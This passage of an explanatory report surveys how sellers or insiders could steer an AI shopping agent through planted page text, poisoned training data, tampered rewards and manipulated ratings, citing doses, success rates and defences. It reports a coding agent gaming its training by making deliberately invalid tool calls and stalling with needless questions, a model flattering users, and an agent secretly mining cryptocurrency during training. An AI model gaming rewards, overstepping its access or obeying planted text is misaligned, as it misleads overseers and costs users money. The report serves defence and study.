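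*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings from actual use. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude endorsed what the user already believed. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations favourably, so a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to prefer such conversations.

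Coding agents receive feedback of this kind too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains its agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. The agent learned to make deliberately invalid requests to its tools when it was likely to fail, because Cursor left examples with invalid requests out of the training data. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed and corrected both problems.

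Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide from real users, because those users are trying to get something done. The argument holds when users can see the failure, as with code that doesn't run. It is weaker for a user who wrongly thinks a flight is booked, or who never learns that a $425 offer existed.

### Outside influence or a by-product of training

OpenAI's flattering update was a by-product of training. No outsider had arranged the ratings or benefited from the flattery. But an outsider could secretly exploit the same kind of training to influence an agent.

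Suppose the $450 seller asks its most satisfied customers to use the shopping agent and rate its recommendations. Every thumbs-up is sincere, but the seller has chosen who gives the ratings. If the same customers had used the agent without being asked, it might have learned the same preference without any outside influence. Williams and colleagues point out that users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their profile.

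Schedules can also favour one side by accident, since models trained on random assignments disagree with each other. A biased schedule is covert influence if a seller paid the scheduler to arrange it, but not if it results from who was free that week.

If the principal is the user, the company that runs the agent can be an outsider too. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active a week or two later. OpenAI withdrew its update, but a company that kept flattery because it brought users back, without telling them, would be using their agent to serve its own interests.

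The trained model may look the same whether or not anyone intended the result, so an investigator needs records of how the company collected the feedback. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the rules for assigning work and what information the scheduler could see. If the raters were users, the company would also need to know whether someone had recruited them.

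## What each route requires, and how the routes combine

A seller that wants to steer the shopping agent will choose a route based partly on what it can access and how long the effect has to last. The table compares the four routes. The dose is the smallest amount that produced a clear effect in an experiment, though a seller wouldn't always want that effect.

| | Adversarial inputs | Data poisoning | Altered rewards | Manipulated feedback |
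|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A page, review or message that the agent will read | Web pages that a developer may collect, or the fine-tuning data | The scoring program, its logs or sensors, or the clicks and purchases it counts | A user account, an annotator's job, or control over who rates what |
| Knowledge needed | None, though it helps to rehearse on a copy of the agent | A good trigger and a rough idea of the developer's data | Little for sabotage, but a precise attack must first learn the true rewards | None for thumbs-up ratings, but the whole dataset for choosing the best labels to flip |
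| Smallest dose | One sentence | 9 fine-tuning examples, or 250 pretraining documents | 1% of rewards | 100 ratings |
| Effect of that dose | Made up for a price about 21% higher | Planted a weak habit that later training strengthened, or made a model write gibberish on cue | Ruined a robot's training | Made a model choose false headlines |
| Tested on | Commercial models | A small commercial model, or models with up to 13 billion parameters | A simulation | A model with 7 billion parameters |
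| Takes effect | When the agent reads the text | When the developer releases the trained model | During training | When the developer next trains on ratings |
| Lasts | While the text stays on the page or in the agent's memory | Until retraining removes it or the developer replaces the model | Until the agent relearns from correct rewards | Until later training reverses it |
| Trace | Text in the record of what the agent read | Examples in the training data | False scores in the training log | Ratings linked to accounts, or the schedule of who rated what |
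| Strongest defence | Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | Voting among models trained on separate data | Rescoring a sample with a protected copy of the scorer | Limiting each person's influence and fixing the schedule in advance |
| Its main gap | Planted text can still supply a false price | Too expensive for pretraining large models | Clicks and purchases have no second copy | Fake accounts get round the limit |

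The evidence on inputs is the strongest, because much of it comes from large commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. An attempt usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The log of the agent's actions still showed what had happened, but such logs are too long and complex for most users to check.

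Nearly all the results on reward tampering come from simulated tasks, and the results on manipulated feedback come from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Researchers have tested one defence, separating planning from reading, on commercial models, but the case for another, rescoring rewards, rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

### The $450 seller tries each route

To win the sale through its own product page, the $450 seller has to make up for a $25 (5.9%) price difference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a difference one promotional sentence can offset. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The percentage increase is the sentence's price-equivalent. Models tend to favour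 the first option, so the researchers put each sentence on the first and second product equally often.

With GPT-4o, a claim that a pair of headphones was the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, had a price-equivalent of 12.9%. If that percentage also held for a $425 item, GPT-4o would be evenly split between that item and the same item sold with the claim for about $480, so a seller charging $450 could use the claim to win most of the sales. A recommendation from audio experts had a price-equivalent of 19.8%. A warning that only a few were left had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%, or about $7 on a $425 item, although GPT-4o chose the product with the warning 95% of the time when prices were equal.

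Claude Sonnet was harder to sway. Only two sentences in the comparison between models would have covered the $25: a claim of over 100,000 customers (8.0%), and a statement that nine in ten buyers keep the product, set against a rival's admission that one in ten returns it (7.6%). A filter for planted commands would miss both sentences, and if they are true, they are ordinary advertising rather than covert influence.

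A planted instruction is more conspicuous, but it can work even on an agent that ignores advertising. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two web-browsing agents in a simulated shop, running each on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker had only the access of an ordinary reviewer or seller. When the planted text promoted a product of the same kind as the one the user wanted, it succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other, and disrupted the user's task in only 13% and 8% respectively. Text promoting a product from another category succeeded about 30% of the time. The $450 seller has an advantage because it sells what the user asked for. In the competition, every target action was clearly against the user's wishes, which may help explain the lower success rates there.

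The seller can also post a review on its rival's page. In a 2025 experiment, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* tests a defence against such reviews, which are meant to stop a shopping agent from buying the product it was looking for. Repeated persuasion can also make an agent overpay. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent that had seen offers at about $14 paid $49.99 after reading persuasive text on several search and product pages. But results vary with the setting. Planted reviews often fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simulated shop, but the model mostly resisted planted text in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where such text often redirected all of some weaker models' payments.

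Data poisoning is slower and less certain. The seller has to write hundreds of pages or more, hope that a developer collects them, and wait for the developer to train and release a model. An accomplice with access to the fine-tuning data could poison the model with far fewer examples, but the seller would have to find and pay that person.

To alter the reward, an attacker must either break into the system or make many fake purchases. In the earlier example of an agent that learns from returns, the seller had to make 100 fake purchases from its rival and return them all. At $425 each, these would tie up $42,500 until the refunds arrived, and a sudden rise in returns might attract attention. In the environments that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues class as robust, the seller would have to keep interfering for as long as the agent kept learning.

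An attacker who submits false ratings mostly needs time. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time. At that rate, collecting 200 thumbs-up ratings would take about 465 conversations, or roughly a working day at one minute each. The attack worked best on multiple-choice questions, which resemble a choice between two listed offers. It requires a provider that trains directly on ratings and lets one user submit hundreds of them.

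The seller's own page is therefore by far the cheapest route. The effects of poisoned pretraining data could last longest, because a developer may build several products on one pretrained model and reuse the same text to train the next model. Altered rewards and false ratings also change the model's parameters, but at a later stage of training, which a developer can repeat at less cost.

The user is most likely to notice an attack made through the page, because the planted text stays in the record of what the agent read. Someone who opens that record may also see the $425 offer. If the seller has interfered with training, the direct evidence is in the developer's files, and the user can only notice that the agent keeps choosing expensive offers.

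### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

An attacker can also combine routes, and a planted behaviour that looks negligible at one stage of training can become common at the next. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first added fine-tuning examples in which the model sends the user's question to an attacker's server and uses the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. They then ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks with correct rewards. The tasks came from public datasets, so the server could look up the right answers.

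Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem. Three fail and score 0, while the fourth contacts the server and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, gives the fourth attempt about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then makes the model more likely to contact the server in later groups of attempts.

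In one experiment, Qwen3-8B showed no sign of contacting the server for the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. Across the main experiments, the contact rate rose to between 40% and 98% on training questions and between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones. In another run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%. That would have pleased a developer watching the scores, but it happened mostly because the server was supplying the answers.

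A version with a trigger needed only 30 poisoned examples for Qwen3-8B and 9 for Haiku. The trigger was an instruction that often appears in multiple-choice datasets, so the clean training tasks contained it. Haiku ended up contacting the server on about 73% of prompts with the trigger and 7% of those without it.

The server's replies can also change the model's preferences. In another experiment, the replies included an instruction to copy a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers. Qwen3-8B copied it into answers that earned high scores, so training reinforced the recommendation along with the correct answer. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of its competitor Creality fell from 64% to 21%. The preference appeared even when the model didn't contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the recommendation because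 it identified the instruction as an attempt at advertising, but it remained vulnerable to the other version of the attack, in which it sent users' questions to the server.

The attack uses poisoned data to create the habit and adversarial input to supply the advertising. The unaltered reward function then reinforces both. A developer who checked only the reward function would find it working as intended.

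Automated checks of the transcripts did little better. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled transcripts, and none of the 13 involved the server. Lai and colleagues then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts, only one of them correctly. Its precision was therefore 4.5%, but this figure doesn't show how many server calls it missed. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer who looked specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch them.

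The attack works only if the training environment allows connections to outside servers and the attacker keeps their server running. The planted habit must also be strong enough at the start for training to reinforce it. When the researchers started from a model poisoned at a lower rate of 2%, the same 600 steps of training did not strengthen the habit.

Reinforcement learning strengthens a planted habit if the habit raises the score. If the shopping agent trains on cases with a correct answer key, a planted preference for the $450 seller loses points whenever the $425 offer is right, so training should weaken it. A habit of consulting the seller's price-comparison service would gain points as long as the service gave correct answers. The seller could then make the service give false answers after the agent is released.

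### Poison at successive stages

Clean training can also hide a backdoor without removing it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) studied attacks that poison more than one stage of training. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. They did this by poisoning some of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse, some of the preference comparisons used in the next stage, or both. The table gives results for the smallest model when the second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO).

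| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages refer to different datasets, so their totals aren't a fair measure of the attacker's effort. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 23, while half a percent of the comparisons is about 212 if the researchers used the whole dataset that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned earlier. Moving half a percentage point from the comparisons to fine-tuning made the attack more successful, even though it would have replaced about 212 false comparisons with only about 23 poisoned examples.

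Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance that comes from testing each stage alone. The term fits the results for training with a separate reward model better than the DPO results, where false comparisons alone succeeded more than nine times in ten. With a separate reward model, poisoning 5% of the comparisons achieved almost nothing alone, and clean preference training switched off the backdoor planted in fine-tuning. Poisoning both stages worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

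Clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model suppressed most of the backdoor, and the last stage couldn't restore it, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived. These results probably differ from Lai and colleagues' because clean preference training penalised the harmful answers, whereas clean reinforcement learning rewarded calls to the server.

Other attacks combine different routes. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor through about 200 practice tasks, without altering the answer checker. In one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, harmful answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 14% to 67%. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) combines data poisoning with prompt injection. The model learns from poisoned data to obey any instruction enclosed by a trigger word, and an attacker can later place such an instruction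 where the model will read it. A defence that protects a clean model from planted text may therefore fail on a poisoned one.

### Defences that cover several routes

Limits on what an agent may do can work regardless of how the attacker corrupted it. A rule against contacting unapproved servers would have cut off the attacker in Lai and colleagues' experiments, both during training and after release. Such a rule doesn't prevent a $450 purchase, because the user allowed anything below $500. Ordinary software could reveal the overpayment by showing the cheapest qualifying offer beside the agent's choice. The user would then see the $25 difference whether it came from a planted sentence, poisoned data, a false reward or dishonest ratings. The software would have to get its prices directly from the sellers, and it couldn't compare the offers on qualities that are hard to measure.

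Some designs keep web pages away from the model that writes the plan. They protect against fewer routes than these limits do, because they depend on that model being sound. If someone poisoned its training, only the fixed rules on its actions still protect the user.

Provenance records help with all four routes, though mostly after something has gone wrong. With complete records, an investigator could trace a bad purchase to a web page, a batch of training documents, a change in the scoring program or one user's ratings. The records also have to show who assigned the work, because Liu and colleagues steered models using honest ratings alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, because an insider could otherwise poison the data and then erase the evidence. They consider data checks, model audits, monitoring after release and the security of AI companies' systems significantly underdeveloped.

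A developer can compare the suspect agent with a model trained without the suspect data, rewards or ratings by giving both the same test cases. This works well for a behaviour that always appears. When Lai and colleagues used the attacker's server to promote insecure code, Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code in up to 72% of its answers after training, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned version. If the behaviour depends on a trigger, the two models may look alike until someone finds the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues, who knew their triggers, scored one poisoned model's answers with a clean reward model. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger and −5.23 with the trigger planted during DPO.

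Even models trained on different random assignments of honest raters disagree, so a difference between models doesn't prove an attack. To test for an adversarial input, the owner can keep the same model and change the page. If removing the $450 seller's best-seller claim makes the agent buy at $425, the claim probably caused the agent to buy at $450.

Monitoring an agent's behaviour during training can expose interference with data, rewards or ratings, provided that the behaviour appears before release. A simple count of outside connections would have shown the rise in calls to the attacker's server. Lai and colleagues cite the case of ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a hidden connection and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. Nobody had planted that behaviour, and it was revealed by firewall alerts rather than by the monitoring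 of the training run. Monitoring during training can't reveal behaviour whose trigger never appears in the training tasks, and it doesn't protect against attacks in pages the agent reads after release.

Other defences are more specialised. Ranking instructions by source and filtering for planted commands protect only against adversarial inputs, and planning for the worst case protects only against altered rewards. Voting among models limits the effect of poisoned examples, but it fails if the same corrupted scoring program trains every model. Limiting each user's ratings has no effect on a biased schedule. A developer may need several of these defences. The developer also has to test the finished agent, because the models in Lai and colleagues' experiments seemed almost clean before the final stage of training.
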